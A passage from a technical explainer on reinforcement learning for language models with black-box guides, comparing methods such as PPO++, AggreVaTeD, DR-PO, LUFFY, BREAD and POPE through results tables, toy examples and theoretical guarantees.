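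A less interesting explanation is that a training penalty limited both sets of students. Like most reinforcement learning for language models, this training penalised the student for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty kept every student's score below about 0.9, two guides of different quality could produce nearly the same scores. Later results on the same task, described below, lend some support to this explanation.

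The GPT-3 results also come from a single training run, with one random seed. In another table of the first version, scores for PPO++ and D2LOLS have a spread of about 0.01, so a gap of 0.02 between guides could easily be chance. So could the small margin by which AggreVaTeD scored below GPT-3. The experiment can't show that GPT-3 was the worse guide, but it suggests that GPT-3 was not much better on this task, since a benefit close to the 0.218 difference between the guides would have stood out.

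The students trained directly on the same classifier score that the comparison used, so the comparison also doesn't show that GPT-2 had become the better writer. Some published samples show how a text can score well. One student wrote "a really moving movie that is an amazing film". A student trained with PPO++ called a film clever and entertaining, then rated it both 4/10 and 8/10.

Another test in the first version separates the effects of the two kinds of help. It uses the fine-tuned GPT-2 as the guide and varies both the student's preparation and the main phase of training.

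| Preparation | Main training | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | PPO | 0.767 ± 0.018 |
| AggreVaTeD | PPO | 0.863 ± 0.007 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | PPO++ | 0.883 ± 0.011 |
| AggreVaTeD | PPO++ (this is D2LOLS) | 0.896 ± 0.012 |

Either kind of help improved the result by about 0.1, and combining them added little more. Plain PPO scored 0.03 higher here than in the main comparison, where it scored 0.737. The settings may have differed between the runs, but the discrepancy is another reason not to read much into differences of 0.02.

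Guiding a model to make film reviews more cheerful is easy because almost any fluent model can write a plausible opening, but a difficult proof may need an opening that only a strong model could write. We therefore can't use the film-review results to answer the question about guides for general reasoning that Chang and colleagues left open.

### How much the guide writes

PPO++ and AggreVaTeD both have a weight, $\beta$, that controls how often each model writes the opening. In PPO++, $\beta$ is clearly the fraction of texts that the guide begins. The later version of the paper lists $\beta$ as 0.2 for film reviews and 0.6 for summaries, so the guide began one in five reviews and three in five summaries.

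The two versions define AggreVaTeD's weight, $\beta$, in opposite ways. In the first version's statement of the algorithm, $\beta$ is the student's share of the openings, although the accompanying text reverses this. In the later version, it is the guide's share. The listed settings of 0.8 for film reviews and 1.0 for summaries describe very different experiments depending on the definition.

| Guide's share of the openings | Film reviews | Summaries |
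|---|---|---|
| PPO++ | 20% | 60% |
| AggreVaTeD, if $\beta$ is the student's share | 20% | 0% |
| AggreVaTeD, if $\beta$ is the guide's share | 80% | 100% |

If the last row were right, the guide would have written both the opening and the ending of every summary, and the student would have had no openings of its own to learn from. But the paper describes AggreVaTeD as a method in which the student begins the text. The first definition is therefore more plausible, and this section uses it.

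The results depend more on whether the guide takes part at all than on small changes to its share. PPO++ with a weight of zero is PPO, so the rise from 0.737 to 0.887 in the first version measures the effect of letting the guide begin some of the reviews. In the parsing experiments, a mixture of endings was much safer than relying on a poor expert for all of them. Kai-Wei Chang and colleagues also report that the odds of the coin flip mattered little, and they used even odds. Neither finding establishes the best share when the guide is a large language model, whose openings may be much better than anything the student would write.

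### The later version drops GPT-3

The later version omits the GPT-3 experiment. Its guide is always a copy of the student's starting point, the model after supervised fine-tuning. The guide generates text with nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step. Chang and colleagues still treat the guide as a black box and use only its text.

The change makes the comparison with PPO fairer, since PPO starts from the same fine-tuned model. A guided student no longer has access to a stronger model's knowledge, so any gain must come from how the training is arranged. The change also means these experiments can't show what a stronger guide would add.

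All the methods share a modified objective with three parts. The student gains the reward $R$, loses an amount proportional to its divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$, and gains for assigning high probability to the reference texts in the dataset:

$$R - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \eta \log \pi(\text{reference text})$$

The last term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so every student in these experiments continues to imitate example texts while it learns from rewards. When the team reduced $\eta$, the students' perplexity on the reference texts, which measures how improbable the texts are under the model, rose sharply with both PPO and the guided methods.

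The experiments cover film reviews and two new tasks. In CommonGen, the student is T5-base, a small Google model, which must write a sentence using a given set of words. The reward measures similarity to human sentences by combining CIDEr-D, which compares phrases, and SPICE, which compares the objects and relations described. In TL;DR, the student is GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which must summarise Reddit posts. Its reward model was trained on people's choices between summaries and correctly predicted 70% of such choices in a test. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which another model, Llama2-13B-chat, rated the student's summary above a human-approved reference.

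| Model | Film reviews, sentiment | CommonGen, CIDEr-D | CommonGen, SPICE | TL;DR, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 0.55 | 14.32 | 31.73 | 44.29% |
| PPO | 0.97 | 16.91 | 32.61 | 54.25% |
| PPO++ | 0.97 | 16.94 | 32.75 | 55.01% |
| AggreVaTeD | 0.95 | 16.90 | 32.44 | 48.98% |
| LOLS | 0.93 | 16.91 | 32.80 | Not reported |
| D2LOLS | 0.97 | 16.96 | 32.83 | Not reported |

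### Film reviews

The most striking change is in plain PPO, which rose from 0.737 in the first version to 0.97 in the later one, where it ties with PPO++ and D2LOLS. A guide can't have caused this rise, because plain PPO doesn't use one.

A likely cause is the weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. On film reviews, its weight $\lambda$ fell from 0.1 in the first version to 0.001 in the later one, so the student could move much further towards whatever the classifier rewards. But when Chang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ in a separate test, the rewards changed little, so other changes to the training may have contributed.

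Whatever the cause, the advantage of PPO++ over PPO on this task fell from 0.15 to zero, even though the guide was much the same. The guide helped when ordinary PPO performed badly, but became unnecessary once PPO could nearly reach the maximum score without it. This also weakens the case from the GPT-3 experiment, because GPT-2 can score 0.97 when trained without a guide, well above the 0.867 it reached with GPT-3's guidance.

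### Sentences from given words

On CommonGen, the methods are almost indistinguishable by CIDEr-D. D2LOLS leads PPO by 0.05, while PPO's own scores have a standard deviation of 0.29 over three runs. On SPICE, D2LOLS leads by 0.22, which is larger than the variation between runs but small compared with the 0.88 that PPO alone added to the fine-tuned model's score.

The team also compared results on easy prompts, which have three words to include, and hard prompts, which have more. The fine-tuned model did noticeably worse on the hard ones. AggreVaTeD, LOLS and D2LOLS narrowed this gap, and D2LOLS narrowed it the most. It is unclear whether PPO++ did too, because the main text lists it among the methods with a small gap and the figure caption does not. One would expect a guide to help on harder prompts, and it seems to have done so here even though it had no knowledge that the student lacked.

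The samples are hand-picked, but they suggest that a higher score on the metrics can go with a worse sentence. Given "ball", "fall" and "throw", the fine-tuned model wrote about a man throwing a ball that had fallen to the ground. PPO produced "the ball falling from the throw", which isn't a complete sentence. D2LOLS described the man throwing the ball after it fell.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

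On TL;DR, PPO++ won 55.01% of its comparisons and PPO won 54.25%. The difference is less than one percentage point and comes from one training run of each method, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. PPO++ also achieved a slightly higher reward (6.11 against 6.01) and had lower perplexity on the reference summaries. Across checkpoints from the same runs, it mostly matched or exceeded PPO's reward at a lower perplexity.

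The gap widened when each model wrote eight summaries of a post and the reward model picked the best. PPO++ then won 60.30% of comparisons, PPO 57.53%, AggreVaTeD 54.12% and the fine-tuned model 47.60%. These figures also come from single runs.

AggreVaTeD did worst of the three trained methods, at 48.98% with one summary per post. It improved on its guide's 44.29% but fell well short of PPO. This is to be expected when a weak guide writes the endings, because the student learns which openings suit that guide but gets no practice in finishing a summary better than the guide would. PPO++ uses the same guide but avoids this problem by rewarding endings the student writes itself.

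None of these numbers directly measures accuracy. One post described a friend who seemed to have stolen $20 and later $30. In AggreVaTeD's summary, the couple had lost $120 in two weeks. A reward model that agrees with people only 70% of the time may well fail to penalize such an error.

### Restarting from stored text

If a fine-tuned copy of the student can serve as its guide, the guide's superior ability can't be the only source of improvement. Some of the benefit may come from starting partway through a text. The student then practises from a wider range of situations, and fewer tokens separate its choices from the final score, so it is easier to tell which choices affected the score.

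Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) extended this idea in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* by removing the live guide. Their method, DR-PO, uses stored texts, such as the summaries that people compared when the reward model was being built. The trainer picks a text at random, cuts it at a random point and has the student write the rest. The reward model scores the result, and PPO updates the student as before. In the film-review example, "The film was slow but" would come from a file instead of a new request to the guide.

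Chang and colleagues tested DR-PO on TL;DR with GPT-4 as the judge. Its summaries had a higher win rate than those of PPO and of DPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The advantage held when the same models summarised news articles without further training, so the students had not merely overfitted to the stored Reddit texts. DR-PO also outperformed the baselines at three model sizes on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Chang and colleagues report that it needs no more computation or memory than PPO.

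A trainer with a black-box guide could collect the guide's answers once and then restart the student from any point in them. AggreVaTeD, by contrast, has to keep querying the guide throughout training, because the guide completes openings that the student has just written. The DR-PO experiments were designed to use data the trainer already had, so they don't show whether stored text from a stronger model would work better.

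## What can be proved about matching or beating the guide

Chang and colleagues adapt guarantees from older theory to AggreVaTeD and PPO++. In AggreVaTeD, the guide finishes the student's text, and the guarantee compares the student with the guide. In PPO++, the guide writes some of the openings, and the guarantee compares the student with the best possible policy and doesn't include the guide's own score.

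An invented task is small enough to check both by hand. Every text has two tokens, and each token is either *a* or *b*.

| Text | Reward | Guide's probability of writing it |
|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| *ab* | 0 | 0 |
| *ba* | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *bb* | 1.0 | 0 |

The guide begins with *a* 90% of the time and always ends with *a*, so its average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48. The other 10% of the time it begins with *b*, which is the right start for the best text, *bb*, but it never produces *bb*.

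### When the guide finishes the text

For a student that learns from the guide's completions, the guarantee is

$$V(\text{student}) \ge V(\text{guide}) + H\,\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$$

where $V$ is the average reward when a model writes the whole text and $H$ is the number of tokens. The student's *model class* is the set of all policies that its network could produce with some setting of its parameters. $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the best average advantage over the guide that any one policy in the class can achieve, at the positions the student reaches during training. The full statement also subtracts a term for imperfect learning, which should shrink as training continues.

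In the example, the guide's Q-values and advantages are:

| Text so far | Next token | Q-value if the guide finishes | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | *a* | 0.5 | +0.02 |
| (nothing) | *b* | 0.3 | −0.18 |
| *a* | *a* | 0.5 | 0 |
| *a* | *b* | 0 | −0.5 |
| *b* | *a* | 0.3 | 0 |
| *b* | *b* | 1.0 | +0.7 |

The proof adds up these advantages. It compares three cases: the guide writes both tokens, the student writes the first and the guide the second, and the student writes both. Each step from one case to the next changes the average reward by the guide's advantage for the student's token. For a student that writes *aa*, the average reward rises from 0.48 to 0.50 at the first step and doesn't change at the second. The student's lead of 0.02 is the average advantage of 0.01 per token multiplied by two tokens.

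If the class contains the guide, $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ can't be negative, because the student can copy the guide exactly and the guide's average advantage over itself is zero in every state. This was roughly the case in Chang and colleagues' later experiments, where the guide was a fine-tuned copy of the student. But probably no setting of GPT-2's parameters reproduces GPT-3 in every state, so with GPT-3 as the guide $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ could be negative. The guarantee is therefore consistent with GPT-2 finishing slightly below GPT-3 on film reviews, as it did when trained with AggreVaTeD.

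Even a fully capable student gains little in the two-token task. If it begins with *b*, it learns to write *b* again, gaining 0.7. But training discourages it from beginning with *b*, because the guide would follow with *a* and earn only 0.3. The student settles on *aa*, although changing its first token would now double its reward. Kai-Wei Chang and colleagues prove that when a suboptimal guide writes the endings, a student can miss an arbitrarily large gain in this way. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) describes AggreVaTe as performing one approximate step of policy improvement on the expert, which is why a poor guide can hold the student back.

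The guarantee also applies to the best model that training produces, which may not be the last. Suppose the student has learned the best ending for each opening but still begins with *a* half the time. It then averages 0.75, and further training on the guide's completions lowers that average to 0.5.

### When the guide begins the text

For a student that starts from the guide's text and finishes alone, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

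$$H^2 \times \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{d_{\text{guide}}(s)} \times \varepsilon$$

Here $d^*(s)$ is how often the best policy reaches state $s$, and $d_{\text{guide}}(s)$ is how often the guide does. The largest value of this fraction is the *coverage ratio*. The remaining term, $\varepsilon$, is the average gain the student could still make by changing a single token at the positions where it trains.

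One factor of $H$ comes from small losses adding up across tokens. In the standard argument, the other comes from training the student on whole continuations, because the points where it took over from the guide may make up only one in $H$ of its training positions.

In the example, the best policy always passes through the state *b*, and the guide reaches it 10% of the time, so the coverage ratio is 10. From *b*, the student can try both endings and learn that *bb* earns 1.0. Starting with *b* then becomes the better choice, because its value now depends on the student's own ending.

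A guide that begins in the same way but always ends with *b* would score 0.10, yet it has the same coverage ratio of 10. A guide that always writes *aa* scores 0.50 but never reaches *b*, so its coverage ratio is infinite and the result guarantees nothing. The student might still find *bb* through trial and error.

PPO++ mixes the guide's openings with the student's. If the guide begins one text in five, as in the film-review experiments, and the student never begins with *b*, only 2% of openings contain *b*, so the ratio rises from 10 to 50.

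Long texts make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose the best answer is just over 100 tokens long and the guide gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. The guide writes the first 100 tokens correctly about once in 38,000 attempts, so the coverage ratio is at least 38,000. Multiplied by $H^2$, this exceeds 380 million. If the reward is between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires $\varepsilon$ to be below about 3 in a billion, even ignoring the constant. But the same argument works for any comparison policy, so a trainer can instead compare the student with a good but not optimal policy whose openings the guide writes often.

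*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives a related guarantee for language models that train by continuing from the beginnings of stored, correct solutions. Adding these partly solved problems to the original problems need not change which policy is best, and the student can learn from fewer samples than in standard reinforcement learning. The proof assumes that some policy can fit all the stored solutions perfectly, which again may not hold for a small student.

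### Why blending the two signals can fail

The guarantee for LOLS holds only if the student's advantages and the guide's rarely conflict. For every policy $\pi$, and on average over the states that $\pi$ visits, the difference

$$\max_a A^{\text{guide}}(s,a) + \max_a A^{\pi}(s,a) - \max_a \big[A^{\text{guide}}(s,a) + A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

must be small. The first two terms let each signal choose its favourite token. The last term requires one token to serve both.

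The student that averages 0.75 knows the best endings but begins with *a* half the time. If the student writes the ending, beginning with *b* has an advantage of +0.25 and beginning with *a* has −0.25. If the guide writes it, *a* has +0.02 and *b* has −0.18. The largest advantages from the two signals add up to 0.27, but they belong to different tokens. The best single token, *b*, gives 0.25 − 0.18 = 0.07. More data won't reduce the difference of 0.20 at this state, because the two signals assume different writers for the ending.

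An equal blend still favours *b* here, but a blend that gives the guide's signal 80% of the weight favours *a* and leads the student away from the best text. With D2LOLS, AggreVaTeD would first train the student to produce *aa*, and PPO++ could then train it to produce *bb*. Chang and colleagues state that D2LOLS achieves the LOLS guarantee without requiring a small gap.

### Several imperfect guides

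A second guide begins like the first but always ends with *b*, and it scores 0.10. Despite its low score, it is the better guide once a text has begun with *b*.

*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) proposes judging each state by the highest value that any guide would achieve from there. This value is 0.5 after *a*, achieved by the first guide, and 1.0 after *b*, achieved by the second. A student that chooses each token by these values writes *bb*.

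| Use of the two guides | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Pick one at random to write each text | 0.29 |
| Learn only from the higher-scoring guide's completions | 0.50 |
| In each state, follow the guide with the higher value there | 0.55 |
| Learn from the highest value in each state | 1.00 |

The guarantee compares the student with the best guide for each prompt. If one guide is better at algebra and another at geometry, a capable student should do at least as well as the better guide on each subject. The guarantee gets weaker if the student's class is too limited, as with a single guide, or if the estimates of the guides' values are poor.

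Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, MAMBA, learns these estimates by picking a guide at random to finish the student's attempts. They tested it on four simulated control tasks with partly trained guides. Adding strictly weaker guides could improve learning, but the benefit shrank on the more complex tasks. Each extra guide needs its own value estimate, and MAMBA must learn all of them from the same fixed number of attempts.

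MAMBA also has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how far it looks ahead before relying on the guides' estimated values. At 0, it looks one step ahead, which is the same as AggreVaTeD when there is only one guide. At 1, it is ordinary reinforcement learning. A higher setting allows larger gains over the guides but makes the training signal noisier. On a pole-balancing task with one guide, AggreVaTeD soon beat the guide but stopped short of the best possible score. A setting of 0.9 reached a higher score, while the intermediate setting of 0.5 did worst.

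Choosing guides at random wastes queries. In *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023) choose the guide with the highest plausible value in the current state, which is its estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty. With $K$ guides, their bound on the number of visits needed to identify a state's best guide is lower than the bound for random choice by up to a factor of $K$. Their method beat MAMBA on three of four control tasks. But the bound counts repeated visits to the same state, and exactly the same half-written text seldom recurs in a language model's training, so in practice a network would have to estimate the values of new texts from similar ones.

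In a state where every guide is poor, choosing among them doesn't help. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) extends the set of guides so that the student can keep improving on itself there.

### Students too small to represent the guide

Suppose the student in the two-token task can't write the same token twice in a row. It can then produce only *ab*, which earns 0, and *ba*, which earns 0.3, so no training method can bring it up to the guide's 0.48.

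Learning from the guide's completions now gives the worst possible result. The student begins with *a*, because the guide would finish that text well, and then has to write *b*. The advantages of these two choices are +0.02 and −0.5, so $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is −0.24 and the guarantee falls to 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which is the student's actual score. This is a small version of Ross and Bagnell's example of a narrow road between cliffs. If the student instead learns from its own completions, it finds that starting with *a* leads to 0 and starting with *b* leads to 0.3, so it settles on *ba*.

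In general, even very informative help may not be enough. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) considers a trainer who can ask for the guide's exact Q-value for any token in any state. If the student's class contains the guide, a few queries replace a search whose length depends on the size and variety of the class. If it doesn't, on some tasks the queries don't shorten the search in this way, even when the guide is optimal. In the version that Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) quote in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, the number of queries or trials grows in proportion to the number of candidate policies, which can be as large as $2^H$ for $H$ two-way choices, or more than $10^{30}$ when $H$ is 100. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, reaches the same conclusion. These are worst cases, built so that trying one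 policy reveals almost nothing about the others.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that a milder condition avoids the worst case. At the states the guide visits, they compare the best improvement that any action could make with the best improvement that the student's class can make. If the difference is small, the search doesn't take exponentially long, and the student's unavoidable loss grows only in proportion to $H$. More training can't remove this loss because it comes from the limits of the network.

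Based on their analysis, they also recommend restarting a small student's practice from states that the best policy *it can carry out* would visit. A simulated robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never reach that point by itself, so practice from there is wasted. Data from a weaker policy that is more similar to the student's may cover the useful states better than the expert's data. Adding such data improved results on simulated control and movement tasks.

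In the two-token task, the guide opens with *a* 90% of the time, and the restricted student can earn nothing after that opening. A guide that had the student's limitation and wrote *ba* half the time would score only 0.15, but its coverage ratio for *ba*, the best text the student can write, would be 2 instead of 10.

Plain copying has a similar problem with limited students. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure how far the student's distribution over whole texts is from the guide's, using squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure. If the student can represent the guide, ordinary fine-tuning on enough examples brings this distance close to zero, and the bound on it doesn't get worse for longer texts. So the quadratic growth of errors in the older theory isn't inevitable for such a student.

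If the class doesn't contain the guide, the distance can grow with the text's length $H$ even when a good student exists. When the best policy in the class is at a distance of $\varepsilon^2$, fine-tuning can produce one at about $\varepsilon^2 H$, so a best distance of 0.0001 could become roughly 0.1 for texts of 1,000 tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective that adds up separate losses for each token can avoid growth in proportion to $H$ in the worst case. A different estimator can avoid it, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Their practical method limits the growth to roughly $H$, but it needs the guide's token probabilities, which a black box doesn't provide.

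More examples don't always help a small student either. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a task with two possible labels, that a low-capacity student can learn only the part of the guide's knowledge that its parameters can express. Examples that reveal the rest don't help it.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove a more hopeful result in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* As in DAgger, the guide gives advice in the states the student reaches, and the student sees no reward. The student can come close to the guide's performance if it can represent the guide's Q-values, even if it can't represent the guide's policy. The Q-values can be much simpler than the policy. For example, a guide may follow a complicated rule for choosing between "film" and "movie", but if both words lead to equally good reviews, their Q-values are equal and the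 student doesn't need to learn the rule.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound for limited students, because that bound doesn't assume the student can represent the guide's Q-values. Viano and colleagues also prove that recorded demonstrations alone can't provide the same benefit in general. In tests on simulated control tasks, their algorithm beat copying and DAgger by the most when the student's network was much smaller than the expert's. They didn't test it on language models, and their bound on the number of queries grows with the fifth power of $H$.

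### What the assumptions mean for language models

The guarantee for AggreVaTeD assumes *no-regret learning*, which means that over a long period of training, the student's average result approaches that of the best single policy in its class, chosen with hindsight. Algorithms with this property exist for convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. The training loss of a neural network is not convex, so a student might perform worse than its guide even though some setting of its parameters would match the guide.

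For PPO++, the corresponding assumption is that training makes $\varepsilon$ small. Kai-Wei Chang and colleagues show that this can also be slow. In the worst case, a method that changes one decision at a time needs exponentially many updates, relative to the length of the text, to reach a point where no single change would help.

Both guarantees also assume that the training reward is the true reward. A proof that the student matches its guide on a reward model's score for Reddit summaries would not show that people like the student's summaries as much as the guide's. The basic guarantees leave out the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

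Free restarts are the most realistic assumption for plain text, but a black-box guide must still continue from exactly where the text stops, and a chat model may start a new answer instead. Restarts are also harder for a model that acts outside its own text, because cutting back the transcript doesn't undo actions such as sending an e-mail.

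## Mixing the guide's solutions with the student's own trial and error

GRPO and similar methods learn nothing from a problem when all of a student's attempts at it fail. If the student solves the problem with probability $p$ and makes $n$ independent attempts, this happens with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the student succeeds on 1 in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will all fail 99.2% of the time, and the student will need about 125 such groups to succeed once. If part of a guide's solution raises the success rate to 25%, all eight attempts will fail only 10% of the time.

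Problems this hard are common. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small student failed all eight attempts on nearly half of the problems in a batch of 256. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in a large mathematics dataset, even with 32 attempts at each.

Qu and colleagues also tried to fix this without a guide. A bonus for more varied tokens made the student's output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Adding easier problems reduced the gains on hard ones. After training on 256 hard problems alone, the student solved them in 13.6% of attempts, up from 0.6%, but this rate was only 8.2% with 256 easy problems in the mix and 2.2% with about 1,000. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems that already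 earn rewards at the expense of the rest. The rise to 13.6% shows that unguided practice can still work on hard problems, since one lucky success gives training something to reinforce.

### Adding the guide's solution to the group

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Jianhao Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) put a complete solution from the guide into every group of answers. (A different Yan led the Alibaba study of copied solutions.) In their method, LUFFY, the student writes seven answers to a problem, and the eighth comes from a file of correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1. LUFFY calculates advantages over all eight as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation.

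The guide's influence shrinks as the student improves. If the student's seven answers are all wrong, the average reward is 0.125, so the guide's solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If six of the seven are right, the average is 0.875, and the guide's solution gets only +0.125, the same as each of the student's correct answers.

The update needs a correction because the student didn't write the eighth answer. Reinforcement learning estimates how the student's average reward would change, and that average is over texts the student would write. The standard correction, *importance weighting*, multiplies each token's contribution by the student's probability of writing it divided by the guide's:

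$$r_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{g(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the student writes "slow" half the time and the guide writes it a fifth of the time. The word then appears too rarely in the guide's texts, and a weight of 2.5 corrects for this.

A black-box guide doesn't reveal the denominator $g$, and even if it did, the two models might split the text into different tokens. LUFFY sets $g$ to 1, so each token's weight is the student's own probability of writing it. Training then needs only the guide's stored text, but the correction is no longer exact. Yan and colleagues prove that if the weights stay within bounds, training converges to a point where the gradient vanishes, though the student needn't perform well there.

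Setting $g$ to 1 also makes the push towards a token proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the student writes that token. The push is almost zero for tokens the student rarely writes, and those may be the steps it most needs to learn. LUFFY therefore replaces each weight $r$ with $r/(r+0.1)$. The table compares the resulting push on a token's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, for an advantage of 1.

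| Student's probability of the token | Plain copying | Weight equal to the probability | LUFFY's adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Plain copying makes the largest updates on the tokens to which the student assigns the lowest probability. LUFFY shifts the emphasis to tokens that are unlikely for the student but still plausible. Without this adjustment, the student improved quickly at first but ended up performing about as well as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

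The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems and three sets of questions from other subjects.

| Training | Mathematics, average | Other subjects, average |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Copying alone | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

In mathematics, LUFFY's lead over copying followed by reinforcement learning is only 1.9 points. The difference is larger in the other subjects, where both kinds of copying lowered the student's scores by about ten points or more and LUFFY did not lower them. LUFFY also used 59% of the computing time of the two-stage method. In a separate test on hard problems, LLaMA-3.1-8B's rewards fell to zero under ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY.

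The source of the solutions seems to matter. Qu and colleagues tried LUFFY with human-written solutions and couldn't get it to train stably on their hard problems. Human solutions are usually terse, and a student that reasons at length would rarely write anything like them.

### Starting partway through a solution

A trainer can instead give the student the beginning of a solution and let it write the rest, as in PPO++. BREAD does this only when the student needs it:

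1. The student makes eight attempts. If any of them succeeds, training proceeds as in GRPO.
2. If all fail, the trainer divides a correct solution into ten parts and supplies the first half as a hint. The student makes eight more attempts.
3. If these all fail, the trainer lengthens the hint. If they all succeed, the trainer shortens it.
4. When some attempts succeed and others fail, the student learns from that group.

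Supplying the first steps of the guide's solution makes the student's own attempts more likely to succeed. In a simplified example, if a solution has ten steps and the student gets each right half the time, it completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. With the first eight steps supplied, it succeeds 25% of the time. Once it has learned the last two steps, it can start from earlier points in the solution, until it no longer needs any steps supplied.

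Zhang and colleagues also prove an advantage over copying in an artificial task. The student has to walk from position 0 to position $K$ and at first steps left or right at random. The guide gets there in $T$ jumps, each too long for the student to imitate, so the student learns nothing by copying. Ordinary reinforcement learning is very unlikely to succeed unless the student is allowed roughly $K^2$ steps. A student that practises from each of the guide's stopping points, starting with the last, needs only about $K^2/T$. The proof uses a simplified version of BREAD that memorises successful endings and joins them, so it doesn't cover a neural network that might forget one ending while learning another.

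On real problems, the size of the benefit varied.

| Student and test | GRPO | Copying, then GRPO | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, NuminaMath | 47.5% | 53.7% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 68.1% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, NuminaMath | 34.7% | 24.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 59.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% |

On MATH, copying first worked about as well as BREAD. On the harder NuminaMath, copying made the smallest student worse, and BREAD barely improved on GRPO. BREAD clearly beat both alternatives only with the 3-billion-parameter student on NuminaMath. A hint helps only if the student can follow it, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some students might fail even when given most of a solution. BREAD needed a solution for only 37% of the NuminaMath problems and 19% of the MATH problems.

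### Withdrawing the help

BREAD shortens its hints as the student improves, while other methods shorten them on a schedule. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) describes one such method, UFT, which shortens the supplied part of each solution towards zero over training. UFT also trains the student to write the supplied part itself.

According to *Agent-G²* (2026), methods that follow a schedule reveal the same share of the solution for every problem, while methods that adapt to each problem use extra attempts to find how much to reveal. *Agent-G²* instead draws the length of the revealed part at random from a bell curve, which it estimates for each cluster of tasks from the results of ordinary training. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) sets each problem's hint according to the student's results in the previous pass through the data. It keeps a hinted answer only if it scores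 higher than all the unhinted ones, because even a correct hint can mislead the student.

A black-box guide can write hints as well as solutions. *Beacon* (2026) trains models to reason about images with the help of tools. When all of the student's attempts at a problem fail, Gemini-3.1-Pro tries to solve it by writing and running code. If the solution is correct, Gemini turns it into a hint that leaves out the answer. This check matters because the guide also fails on some hard problems.

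### Solving the problem without the hint

A student that learns to finish a guide's solution may not have learned to start one. In *When All Rollouts Fail*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that hints can lead the student to states it can't reach alone, so that it struggles once the hints are removed. This is the reverse of the coverage problem, because the guide visits useful states that the student doesn't.

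POPE tests whether what the student learns with hints carries over to problems without them. Each hint is the opening of a solution written by a person, kept as short as possible while still leading the student to at least one success. If no opening works, POPE picks a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half the training problems include the hint, and the other half are the same problems without it. The hint's length never changes, and the student never trains on the hint's text.

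| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, at least one success in 16 | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Copying the full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with POPE's hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |

The student trained on the hard problems, so the first two columns measure whether it learned to solve familiar problems. The problems from HMMT, a university-run contest for school students, were new to it. The student improved on both. Hints also countered the damage from easy problems. With about 1,000 easy problems in the mix, hints raised success on the hard problems from 2.2% to 14.0%.

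Qu and colleagues argue that the carry-over happens because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps. A student with a hint therefore tends to rework parts of it in its own words and practises from points it could have reached alone. To check this, the team told the student not to repeat or rephrase anything in the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on the same problems without them.

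BREAD's student also got better at solving problems without hints. Zhang and colleagues took 500 problems that the student had failed three times after copying, trained it on 400 of them and tested it on the other 100. Accuracy on those 100 rose clearly with BREAD but hardly at all with copying, GRPO or the two combined.

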